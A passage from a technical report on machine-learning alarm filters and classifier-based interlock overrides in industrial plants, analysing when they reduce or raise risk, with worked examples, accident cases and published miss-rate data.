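The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm, assuming the action is simple and well documented. Suppose the flood of 10,000 alarms a year has raised that to 0.2, and the filter described above brings it back to 0.1 by cutting the display to about 500 alarms a year. The filter helps if *s* is below 0.11. At its actual *s* of 0.05, the alarm layer fails on 14.5% of real alarms instead of 20%, so the plant is safer even though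 the filter hides a real alarm every two years. But if operators were already coping fairly well, with a *p*_0 of 0.12, the filter would help only if *s* were below 0.022, so at 0.05 it would make the plant less safe.

The benefit thus depends on how much operators improve, and the evidence on that is mixed. In driving experiments reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. The paper also cites other simulator studies in which compliance stayed similar despite different false-alarm rates. Control-room operators may respond differently from drivers, but a plant should still measure the change in response rather than assume it. Operators who trust a filter may also stop looking for what it has hidden, which would raise *p*_1.

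For interlocks, the benefit is fewer spurious trips. Hauge and colleagues point out that a trip leads to a restart, "with all of its potential hazards". A gate that prevents spurious trips reduces risk if the hazardous restarts it avoids outnumber the hazardous events it adds:

trips avoided per year × chance of a hazardous event per restart > demands per year × (1 − PFD_0) × *s*

With one demand a year and an *s* of 0.01, the gate adds about 0.01 hazardous events a year. If it avoids 20 trips a year and one restart in 1,000 goes badly wrong, it prevents 0.02 events a year, twice as many as it adds. If only one restart in 10,000 goes badly wrong, it prevents 0.002, a fifth of what it adds. This comparison assumes that the events are equally severe. A plant should also compare the gate with the alternatives, as well as with doing nothing. A plant that can cut its alarms by prioritising them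 better, as the Bremanger metal works did, has much less to gain from a learned filter.

### Working back from a safety target to a model's error rate

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, works backwards from an acceptable level of risk to the performance a model needs. The example is an aircraft system that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs in camera images and warns pilots when they taxi towards one. The safety assessment allows the system to miss the sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

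The system has time to examine 12 images before it must warn the crew, and it confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If misses are independent, the binomial distribution shows that the system meets its target of one missed sign in 5,000 at a miss rate of up to about 12.4% per image. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. A gate could use the same logic by suppressing a stop only if at least 7 of 12 images show a pallet.

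The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Successive images of the same sign are very similar, so a network that misses the first may well miss them all. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network never detects it, but the network always detects the others. Its miss rate per image is only 0.01, ten times better than the requirement, yet the system misses one sign in 100, fifty times the permitted rate. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them. This is reasonable only if testers check the target for whole taxi operations directly, with realistic image sequences. For a learned gate, the equivalent is to measure *s* per demand, not per image.

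Other researchers try to estimate the risk while the system is running. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, did this for a simulated convoy of automated vehicles that read speed signs. A monitor compares each incoming image with the training data and flags it if the difference is statistically significant. A Bayesian network (a graph of linked probabilities) combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, distance and sensor quality. A flag makes a fallback mode more likely, even when speed and distance look safe.

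The same method could make a learned gate more cautious when steam or new overalls produce images unlike its training data. But the classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar-looking one, so a plant would have to measure how many wrong suppressions the monitor catches on real demands before using a lower *s* in the formula.

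## How do anomaly detectors suppress alarms, and why do they silence real ones?

An anomaly detector hides alarms when the plant's data look normal, which, as noted earlier, does not guarantee that the plant is safe.

### Chattering alarms and alarm floods

A *chattering* alarm switches on and off repeatedly within a short time, usually because a noisy measurement is close to its alarm limit. If the limit is 3.20 bar and the reading wobbles between 3.19 and 3.21, the operator may get a new alarm every few seconds. In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) defines a flood as beginning at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five.

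Plants usually take their alarm-rate targets from three documents. ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), is the American standard for alarm management, and IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), or IEC 62682, is the international one. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of an equipment users' guide better known as EEMUA 191. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three give 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. ISA considers fewer than 6 an hour very likely acceptable and more than 30 very likely too demanding. The Bremanger metal works went from about 208 alarms an hour to just under 6.

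These numbers are rules of thumb drawn largely from the experience of companies on the committees, and ISA acknowledges that not everyone agrees with them. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the measurement recover.

A low average can hide floods. A plant with 10,000 alarms a year averages about one an hour, but several hundred may come at once. The guidance therefore has separate targets for peaks. The IChemE Safety Centre compiled these in 2021, when EEMUA 191 was in its third edition:

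| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Chattering and fleeting alarms | fewer than 1 | more than 5 |

Chattering alarms can usually be fixed without machine learning. A *deadband* keeps the alarm on until the pressure falls to, say, 3.15 bar, and a delay filters out crossings shorter than a few seconds. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with the few alarms that cause most of the load, since fixing them takes little effort. Alarm floods are harder to fix because many of the alarms are correct.

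### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid into a vessel that had no other outlet. The liquid eventually went through the relief system into the flare pipework, which could not cope with it, and a pipe failed.

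HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective, and that the control-room graphics gave them no proper overview of the process. According to HSE's full investigation report of 1997, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. At ten minutes per alarm, one operator would have needed almost 46 hours to work through them. Operators in this position tend to abandon the alarm list and look for the cause some other way, so even a correct and urgent alarm may have no effect.

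### From sensor window to hidden alarm

A typical detector works in six steps:

1. **Window.** The program collects the latest readings from *m* sensors over *w* time steps into one list, *x*. The reactor monitor described earlier used single snapshots of 42 numbers, so a window of ten snapshots would contain 420.
2. **Scaling.** It subtracts each reading's normal mean and divides by its normal standard deviation: *z*_j = (*x*_j − μ_j) / σ_j.
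3. **Reconstruction.** It compresses *z* and tries to rebuild it. With principal components, the compressed version is *t* = *P*ᵀ*z* and the rebuilt one is *ẑ* = *Pt*, where the columns of *P* are the directions in which normal data vary most. An *autoencoder* does the same job with a neural network that has a narrow middle layer. Training adjusts the network to make the average reconstruction error on normal data as small as possible.
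4. **Error.** The reconstruction error is *Q* = Σ(*z*_j − *ẑ*_j)². Principal-component monitors usually also compute *T*² = Σ *t*_i² / λ_i, where λ_i is the normal variance along direction *i*. *Q* is large when the readings break their usual pattern, and *T*² is large when they follow the pattern unusually far.
5. **Threshold.** Engineers set limits for both numbers, for example so that 99% of normal windows fall below each.
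6. **Decision.** When the alarm logic raises an alarm, the gate hides it if *Q* and *T*² are both below their limits and otherwise shows it.

Suppose a reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar and 200 °C, with standard deviations of 0.1 bar and 5 °C. Pressure and temperature both rise and fall with the load, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The main direction is then (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 1.9. If the readings are normally distributed, the 99% limits are about 0.66 for *Q* and 6.6 for *T*². The pressure alarm sounds at 3.20 bar, and the window is a single snapshot.

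| Readings | *z* | *ẑ* | *Q* | *T*² | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.22 bar, 210 °C | (2.2, 2.0) | (2.1, 2.1) | 0.02 | 4.6 | Hide |
| 3.22 bar, 201 °C | (2.2, 0.2) | (1.2, 1.2) | 2.0 | 1.5 | Show |

In the first row, the pressure and temperature have risen together, as they do whenever the load goes up, so the detector suppresses the alarm. In the second, only the pressure has risen, so the detector leaves the alarm on the display. But a heater stuck on full power could also produce 3.22 bar and 210 °C. Because a harmless load change gives the same readings, no threshold could distinguish the two.

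The 99% limit is also suspect. Engineers choose a high limit for detectors that raise alarms, to avoid false ones. When a detector hides alarms instead, the same high limit makes it hide more. The limit is also set using only normal data, so it fixes how often the detector will treat normal operation as strange but gives no information about *s*, the share of real alarms it will hide.

Such a detector would probably have done little to help the operators at Milford Haven. The storm had pushed the plant far from normal running, so most windows would have scored above the limit and nearly every alarm would have stayed on the display. This kind of filter removes alarms best when the plant is running normally and operators need the least help.

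### Learning from operators, or grouping by cause

Another approach is to train a classifier on how operators responded to past alarms. Each alarm becomes a training example, described by features such as its type, its priority, the time since it last sounded and the other alarms active at that moment. The label records whether anyone acted on it. Decision-tree methods such as random forests suit this kind of tabular data. The classifier can learn to hide an alarm even when the plant looks abnormal, if operators usually ignored it in similar circumstances. It can therefore reduce the number of alarms shown during a flood, but it relies on operators having judged past alarms correctly.

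Grouping methods are designed to identify which fault caused a set of alarms, so that the operator sees one event instead of fifty alarms. *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris, 2021) treats the fault as a hidden state and the alarms as its visible output. The model learns from example sequences how likely each fault is to produce each alarm and how likely one fault is to follow another. Given a new alarm sequence, it finds the most probable series of faults and reports the fault that appears most often in that series.

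Suppose a cooling failure produces a high-temperature alarm with probability 0.6 and a high-pressure alarm with probability 0.3, and a stuck valve produces them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.6. If both faults are equally likely at first and the fault does not change, the sequence "high temperature, high pressure" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09 under the cooling failure and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03 under the stuck valve. The model reports a cooling failure. (In this simplified case the order of the alarms makes no difference, although the order often contains the best clue to the cause.)

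A method that groups alarms under the event it diagnoses can keep every alarm available, so an operator who doubts the diagnosis can check it. A wrong diagnosis is still dangerous, because it sends the operator to the wrong equipment. The method also assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, and it always picks a fault from its list, even when the real one isn't on it.

In *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system*, Schroth, Hake and colleagues (2022) outline a concept for helping operators in a paper mill. One of several options they suggest is a cruder filter that shows only alarms with an entry in the system's knowledge base. That might be tolerable for paper quality, but it would be a very bad rule for safety alarms because it would hide those from any fault that nobody had seen before.

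### How much should a filter suppress?

The clearest statement of the design problem comes from cybersecurity, where analysts face similar floods of alerts about possible attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define the objective as follows:

minimise P(suppress | real), subject to P(suppress) ≥ τ

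The first probability is *s*, and τ is the share of all alerts that the filter must remove. The formula suits plants in one respect, because missing a real alarm there also does far more harm than raising a needless one.

However, the fixed suppression rate, τ, can force the filter to hide real alarms. Suppose τ is 90%, and a real upset produces 100 alarms, of which 60 need action. If the filter had to meet the target during the upset, it would have to remove 90 alarms. Only 40 are harmless, so it would hide at least 50 that need action, however good the model was. A target averaged over a year wouldn't force the filter to do this, but removing alarms during a flood would still help it meet the target.

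Ndichu and colleagues also describe the reverse formulation, which suppresses as many alarms as possible while keeping *s* within a set limit. This suits a plant better because the limit can come from the risk assessment. Their typical limit for working security systems, below 2%, would often be too high for a plant. For the SIL 2 function in the previous section, *s* could be no more than about 0.8%.

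Results from security centres are hard to transfer, even when they look impressive. DeepCASE, one of the systems surveyed, cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. In a different centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. If both figures applied to the same alerts, DeepCASE could be underestimating the risk of up to a tenth of the real attacks.

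### Faults that look like normal operation

Some faults are too small to stand out from the noise, at least at first. Controllers make them harder to detect by compensating for their effects. If a cooling system loses some of its capacity, the controller opens the coolant valve further and the temperature stays the same. The fault now shows in the valve position, but that may still be within its normal range, and the temperature starts to rise only once the valve is fully open.

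A detector that watches many sensors can also miss a large change in one of them. Suppose it adds up the squared errors of 30 independent readings, each scaled to a variance of one. Noise alone gives a total of about 30, and the 99% limit is about 51. An error of four standard deviations in one reading raises the total to around 46, still below the limit. The detector then suppresses that sensor's own alarm, which was correct, because the other 29 readings are normal.

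For this reason, the first alarm in a causal chain is especially likely to be suppressed. If a coolant pump fails, the low-flow alarm might come first, the high-temperature alarm four minutes later, and the interlock trip at nine minutes. When the flow drops, nothing else has changed, so the overall score is low. By the time the score passes the limit, the temperature alarm is on the display, and the operator has lost four of the nine minutes and the alarm that pointed to the pump. Longer windows add to the delay because they average the first minute of trouble with many minutes of normal running. Some training procedures also discard early signs. Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris count a measurement as affected by a fault only if it stays in alarm for a set time, so a brief first alarm may never enter the training data.

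A faulty sensor can cause a detector to suppress a real alarm. In the second row of the numerical example, the pressure had risen while the temperature stayed at 201 °C, and the detector showed the alarm. If the temperature sensor had been reading 9 °C too high, the detector would have received 3.22 bar and 210 °C and hidden the alarm. At Milford Haven, any model that used the indicated valve position would have treated the shut valve as open.

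### Training that makes a fault look normal

Plants change slowly as catalysts age and heat exchangers foul. A detector that is never retrained gradually classifies more ordinary operation as abnormal, so it suppresses fewer alarms. This errs on the safe side but makes the filter useless, so engineers are tempted to retrain it regularly on recent data. However, retraining can also make the detector classify a developing fault as normal. Suppose the pressure rises by 0.2 standard deviations a week, and each week the plant retrains the detector on the previous four weeks of data. After 15 weeks the pressure is three standard deviations above its original level, yet it has never been more than about half a standard deviation above the average of the detector's training data.

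Changes of operating mode cause trouble more abruptly. If the training data cover only full production, almost everything in a start-up looks abnormal and the filter suppresses few alarms. Training one model on all modes together to fix this can make things worse. For example, if a reactor runs at 2.0 bar on low load and 3.0 bar on full load, with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar in each, a steady reading of 2.5 bar is ten standard deviations from normal in either mode. If the training data contain equal amounts from each mode, 2.5 bar is also the pooled average, so a detector that uses only this pressure would give it the lowest possible anomaly score. Separate models for each mode avoid this if the system always identifies the plant's current mode correctly.

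Classifiers trained on operators' actions have a different weakness because operators sometimes ignore real alarms. Suppose the history contains 100 real alarms, and overloaded operators failed to act on 20 of them. The training data then label those 20 as nuisance alarms. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly has an *s* of 0.2, yet it would get a perfect score when tested against the same labels. Hiding alarms that operators previously missed can still do harm, because they missed them due to the overload that the filter was bought to relieve and might have caught them on a quieter display.

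The label can also be wrong when an operator did respond, because pressing the acknowledge button may only stop the noise. Once the filter is running, nobody acts on the alarms it hides, so the next round of training data marks them as needing no action even if they did, which reinforces the filter's errors. A plant can break this loop by showing operators a random sample of the alarms the filter would have hidden, or by having engineers judge old alarms by what happened to the process afterwards.

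### Tests on simulated plants

The standard test problem in this field is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with a set of programmed faults, which engineers at Eastman Chemical published in 1993. Principal-component monitors detect many of these faults quickly, but three are notoriously hard to detect: a step change in the temperature of one feed, random variation in that temperature, and a sticking cooling-water valve. Their effects are small and the controllers compensate for them, so basic monitors flag them hardly more often than they flag normal running. A filter built on such a monitor would treat the plant as healthy throughout. That is acceptable for a mild temperature change, which needs no alarm, but a sticking valve may get worse.

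Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris tested their fault-finding model on the same plant. It identified the cause with high accuracy, even from the first part of an alarm sequence. This is encouraging for early diagnosis, but the model chose only among faults its developers had listed and simulated in advance.

Sudarshan and Seider (2024), in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, study faults that nobody has listed. They let random noise disturb a simulated reactor and look for the rare paths from normal running to an unsafe or unreliable state. Waiting for one to occur by chance would take far too long, so they divide the route into stages, for example by temperature. Whenever a run reaches the next stage, they save its state and start several new runs from there.

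This gives each saved state a *committer probability*, the chance that a run from that state will end in the undesirable state. It is the sum of the committer probabilities of the next-stage states that the runs reach, divided by the total number of runs from the saved state. If ten runs start from a saved state and three reach next-stage states with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the saved state's probability is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.06. A model then learns to predict this probability from temperatures, concentrations and other measurements.

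This quantity suits an alarm filter better than reconstruction error because it measures how likely the plant is to get into trouble rather than how unfamiliar the readings are. The benchmark compares eight algorithms, from a linear model to deep neural networks, on five datasets from two simulated reactors. It judges them by prediction error, computing time, and the number and efficiency of the alarms they would raise. Including the alarms is an improvement because a model with a small average error can still be wrong near the alarm threshold.

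Two of Sudarshan and Seider's choices probably make their test easier than real use. They split the data at random, so closely related states from one branching simulation can end up in both the training set and the test set. Before splitting, they also remove states whose probabilities are far from the average for their stage, and some of those may be the unusual paths that matter most. Unusual cases were also a problem for Schroth and colleagues, whose quality forecasts from real paper-mill data got worse for rare values.

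### The 2025 study of operators

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had no support. A second had a display that filtered out non-critical alarms, a third had that display and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI system that diagnosed the fault and suggested steps. Each participant faced three faults, and the analysis covered 87 of the 92. The filter was not a trained model, so the experiment tests the benefit of filtering without the errors a trained model could introduce.

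The hardest fault, a failure of the cooling control, produced an alarm flood, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Those with filtered alarms made fewer errors than those without support (p = 0.034). This is modest evidence because it was one of about 30 comparisons between the two groups. The AI system clearly shortened reaction and recovery times for the two easier faults. During the flood, it significantly affected only the number of alarms people acknowledged.

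Amazu and colleagues then fitted two statistical models to the results. These are the models' estimates of the chance of success during the flood:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| All of these and AI support | 31% | 45% |

The two columns rank different supports as best. The Bayesian network is probably the better guide, because the regression treats the group number, from 1 to 4, as a single quantity, which pushes its estimates towards steady improvement from one group to the next. Each group has fewer than 25 people, so neither ranking is reliable.

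The disagreement affects how large *s* can be while a filter still reduces risk. Under the previous section's condition, the limit is about 0.58 using the Bayesian network's figures for unfiltered and filtered alarms, and about 0.18 using the regression's. Both limits are generous because unaided participants failed so often, and experienced operators would probably fail less.

The Bayesian network also predicted which participants would make errors. It caught 77.8% of the errors, and 83.8% of its error predictions were correct. The number of alarms was the most informative predictor, but this does not show that hiding alarms would have prevented the errors, because someone who handles a fault badly also causes more alarms.

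### How far simulated faults represent real ones

A good simulator reproduces how a disturbance spreads through pipes and vessels, and developers can vary the size of the fault and add realistic sensor noise. It is much less reliable for predicting which faults will occur. Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris take their list of faults from a safety review, and such reviews miss some. Sudarshan and Seider note that hazard studies had not identified the root cause of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Their noise-driven method can find unlisted paths, but only those that the simulator's equations allow. It will not find a valve that is shut but shown as open on the screen unless someone has programmed that possibility.

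Real accidents also combine faults that simulations usually introduce one at a time. The Milford Haven accident involved a lightning strike, a fire in another unit, a valve with a false position reading, and an earlier plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. A filter that misses simulated faults will very likely miss real ones, so simulation is useful for rejecting bad filters. A high score is much weaker evidence that a filter will catch real faults, because it covers only the faults someone thought to simulate.

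Replaying a plant's own alarm history through a filter avoids the need for a simulator. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends this for any proposed change to an alarm system, using the past month or year of alarms. The replay gives a good estimate of the suppression rate but a poor one of *s*, because a year of history may contain only a handful of real alarms, and perhaps none from the fault that matters most.

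## How do classifiers override interlocks, and when do they miss a person?

A classifier that overrides a light curtain replaces conventional muting, using a camera image or a lidar scan (a map of distances measured with laser pulses) instead of a few simple sensors.

### How muting works

In one common layout, the conveyor has four muting sensors, two in front of the light curtain and two behind it:

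1. The pallet reaches the first sensor, which starts a timer.
2. It reaches the second sensor while still covering the first. The controller suspends the curtain and lights a warning lamp.
3. It passes through the curtain and covers the two sensors on the far side.
4. It starts to clear the far sensors, and the controller reactivates the curtain.

In the version documented for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, the timer limits the whole muting period, so a pallet jammed in the gap cannot keep the light curtain muted indefinitely.

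ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* quotes the muting rules from IEC 61496-1, the standard for light curtains and similar devices. At least two independent, hard-wired signals must start the muting, and conflicting signals must prevent it. Muting cannot begin once the curtain has tripped. It must end as soon as one of its signals changes, and the controller may not rely only on the curtain being clear again to end it.

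These rules make it hard for a person to trigger muting by accident. In Schneider Electric's *Additional signal sequence diagram*, someone breaks the beam of one muting sensor and then walks into the curtain, and the machine stops because the sequence is incomplete. But a person can still slip in beside a pallet while the curtain is off. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the revised standard on using such equipment, includes layouts that guard against this with swing doors or an extra light curtain.

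A muting controller checks only that an object is long enough to cover two sensors at once and fast enough to clear them in time, not that it is a pallet. Its four on-off signals have 16 combinations, so a technician can test them all, along with their order and timing. A camera image has far more possible values than anyone could test. However, a classifier can handle crooked or oddly shaped loads that would fail the muting sequence, and it might detect a person beside the pallet.

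### From image to stopping distance

A typical person detector proposes boxes around parts of the image and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and merges duplicates. Another rule turns the remaining boxes into a decision to stop the robot or let it run. The interlock acts on that decision, and if the robot has to stop, it then needs time to brake.

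Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score, a measure that combines the share of people found with the share of detections that are correct. F1 gives a missed person and a false alarm about equal weight, which is wrong for a safety gate. Agarwal, Chandra Sekar and Vemula (2026) set their detector's threshold this way in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, and the detector missed one person in eight even on the images used to choose the threshold.

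Each step also takes time, during which a person keeps walking. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala, 2026), the tracking clips had three scans a second, and the tracker reported a person only after two successful matches. Detection and tracking took about 0.04 seconds per scan on a powerful server.

Suppose the robot cell used the same system to check for a person before letting the light curtain stop the robot. The table assumes that the curtain and stop circuit take 0.05 seconds to respond, the robot takes 0.5 seconds to brake, and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that machine builders commonly use.

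| Time in seconds | Curtain alone | With lidar, 3 scans a second | With lidar, 10 scans a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain and stop circuit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wait for first scan | – | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Wait for second scan | – | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Processing | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Braking | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.55 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| Distance walked | 0.9 m | 2.0 m | 1.3 m |

A curtain one metre from the arm's reach would be far enough away on its own, but too close with either lidar check. At three scans a second, each scan that misses the person adds another half metre. On a forklift moving at 3 metres per second, the lidar check would use up 2.1 metres before the brakes came on. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would take another 2.25 metres. ("What do standards and the law require?" covers the legal status of such braking.)

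Moving the curtain further away helps only with late detections. If the detector never finds the person, no distance is enough.

### Adding a stop or withholding one

A classifier may be able only to add a stop, for example by cancelling muting when it detects a person beside a pallet, or it may be able to block a stop that the light curtain would otherwise trigger. The same error rate has very different consequences in the two cases.

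Suppose a classifier misses 5% of people. In the cell where people walk through the gap 50 times a year, a classifier that can withhold stops would leave the robot running 2.5 times a year when the curtain alone would have stopped it. If the cell instead keeps its conventional muting and someone slips in beside a pallet twice a year, a classifier that can only add stops would catch 95% of those entries and cut the unprotected ones from 2 a year to 0.1. To match that, the withholding classifier would need a miss rate of 0.2%, which is 25 times lower.

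A false alarm from the add-only classifier, such as mistaking a pallet for a person, causes a spurious trip. If the withholding classifier makes the same mistake, the robot stops as it would have without the classifier, and the plant loses some of the benefit it paid for. Both effects give production staff a reason to ask for a threshold that produces fewer "person" results, but that change also makes the classifier miss more people.

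A product description does not always show whether a classifier can only add protection or can also remove it. For example, a plant may install a camera that slows a robot when someone approaches, then remove a fence or raise the robot's normal speed because of the camera. The robot is then safe only when the camera detects people reliably, because a "no person" output lets it run at a dangerous speed.

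### Why people defeat interlocks

Suppliers can argue that a smarter interlock is safer because workers have less reason to disable it. Workers do disable interlocks. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study published by the German accident insurers, drew on a questionnaire for about 1,000 safety experts and a closer analysis of about 200 machines. According to the insurers' press release, now on the DGUV website, the experts estimated that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had bypassed protective devices. Later accounts, including KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), often give this as 37% of protective *devices*, which is a different quantity.

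DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey, conducted from 2020 to 2022, of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. The drop from 37% may not be a real improvement, because both figures are estimates rather than counts and the newer survey recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media.

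The details matter more for learned gates. When DGUV asked which tasks led people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1% setup and 51.1% repair. Respondents also said how often people defeated each type of safeguard:

| Type of safeguard | Share saying "frequently" or "permanently" |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 45.4% |
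| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure mats | 14.9% |

A pallet classifier would mostly work with light curtains, which are in the group of safeguards that people defeat least often. It would prevent needless stops for pallets, but it would not remove the main reason people defeat guards. A technician who opens a door to watch a jammed gripper wants the machine to move while someone is in the cell. An accurate classifier would detect the technician and stop the machine, so the technician would still have a reason to defeat the safeguard. The technician needs a safe way to run the machine during the repair, for example at low speed. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, blames much of the defeating on machines that lack such solutions.

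In the DGUV survey, 72.4% of safety professionals nevertheless chose "intelligent safeguards" as a useful measure against people defeating safeguards, more than chose any other option. The category includes cameras that distinguish people from machinery and control systems that detect when someone has defeated a safeguard. These answers are opinions about what would help, not evidence from plants that tried them. Respondents also estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% where they did not.

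A classifier that withholds the stop signal could even make the light curtain easier to defeat. If the robot keeps running whenever the classifier reports a pallet, a worker in a hurry could leave a pallet in the camera's view.

### People who do not look like people

Workers clearing faults also kneel, lean into machinery and reach behind goods, which are positions that detectors handle badly. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine* summarises a US government record from 2024 in which a machine caught and crushed an operator at a cheese manufacturer. The employer said the operator may have gone in to straighten a crooked box.

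**Unusual postures.** Agarwal and colleagues, who work for a company whose robots operate on solar construction sites, rendered 200 construction scenes several times, changing only the people. Their detector found 54.6% of standing figures, but about 17 percentage points fewer when the same figures knelt, bent or held other poses from site footage. Crouching people also look smaller, so the researchers repeated the test on 130 people with matched heights. A gap of 18 to 25 points remained, compared with 29 before matching.

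The training data may contribute to the problem. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent people made up about 2% of the examples that the company's automatic labelling process kept. The process discards examples in which it cannot locate the person's joints with enough confidence. Depending on which of four measures is used, it was 26% to 66% as likely to keep these low poses as other poses. Collecting more video might not help, because the same filter would discard many of the new examples.

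In tests on road images, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that hiding any one body joint significantly raised the rate at which detectors missed pedestrians. A typical case was a person behind a low, wide obstacle, with only the head and upper body showing. A worker behind a half-loaded pallet would look much the same. Detectors also missed people more often from the side than from the front or back, and a camera facing along a conveyor would see someone crossing it from the side.

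**Reflective clothing.** High-visibility clothing, which is meant to help drivers notice workers, may make them harder for some sensors to detect. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of automatic emergency braking on three cars by IIHS, a US insurance research institute. According to Newswav's *Car safety tech has 'blind spot' for high-vis jackets, study suggests*, two of the cars hit a dummy wearing reflective strips, and one of them also failed to slow for a dummy in a high-visibility jacket. The tests used car sensors at night, so they do not show how often this would happen in a warehouse, but they are a good reason to include the site's own workwear in any test.

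*Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments* (2025) reports that glare, shadow and poor light made it harder for a vision model to find the fork holes in a pallet. At a distance, the model also mistook dark shelves and rectangular shadows for those holes. When a classifier can override an interlock, a false pallet detection is the dangerous error because it can cancel a stop. Airborne dust can also blur a camera image and scatter a lidar's laser pulses.

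A person may ride on a pallet, push one or carry a box. If the classifier can give the whole image only one label, it may choose "pallet", which is partly correct but omits the person, who could be killed as a result. The software should therefore check for a person separately, even when it has already found a pallet.

**A default of "no person".** A person detector usually has no output that means "the area is empty". It produces a list of people, and the gate treats an empty list as proof that nobody is there. A covered lens or blinding glare can produce the same empty list. Requiring a confident "pallet" result before withholding a stop removes some of this danger, though not the danger of a person standing next to a real pallet. ("Which designs stop the component's mistakes from causing harm?" covers monitors and redundant sensors that can catch such failures.)

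### Miss rates in recent tests

Several groups have tested person detectors in or near industrial settings. *A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics* (2024) describes a sensor that detects people around robots by their body heat, with a delay of at most 10 milliseconds. Jayawickrama and colleagues tested five lidar detectors on 76 scans of an indoor crane workspace with 10 people.

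| Test | Condition | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Simulated construction site, standing | 45% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Same scenes, poses from site footage | about 63% |
| Jayawickrama and colleagues | Best detector, within 5 m | 15% |
| Jayawickrama and colleagues | Best detector, within 1 m | 3% |
| Jayawickrama and colleagues | Two detectors without site training, within 5 m | 48% and 57% |
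| *A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor* | Two methods combined | 1.6% |

These miss rates are all far above the one in 5,700 crossings that the robot cell would need for SIL 2. But the detectors were research prototypes. The construction detector had only 200 training images, and the lidar detectors had only 29 scans from the site. Even those 29 scans made a large difference to the lidar results, so a plant should not expect a detector developed for road traffic to work from a crane without retraining.

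The tests also define a miss differently. Agarwal and colleagues counted a detection only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 50%, while the lidar test required 10%. Some construction workers counted as missed may therefore have been detected with a badly placed box that would still have triggered a stop.

These rates are also per image or scan, not per crossing, and a detector may miss someone kneeling behind a load in every image.

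IEC warns that a SIL or performance level, which grades the hardware's reliability, is not enough to show that a device is suitable, because suitability also depends on the sensing method and the environment. If a sensing technology has no safety standard of its own, its suitability as the only protection is "unknown".

### The deaths in Goseong, South Korea

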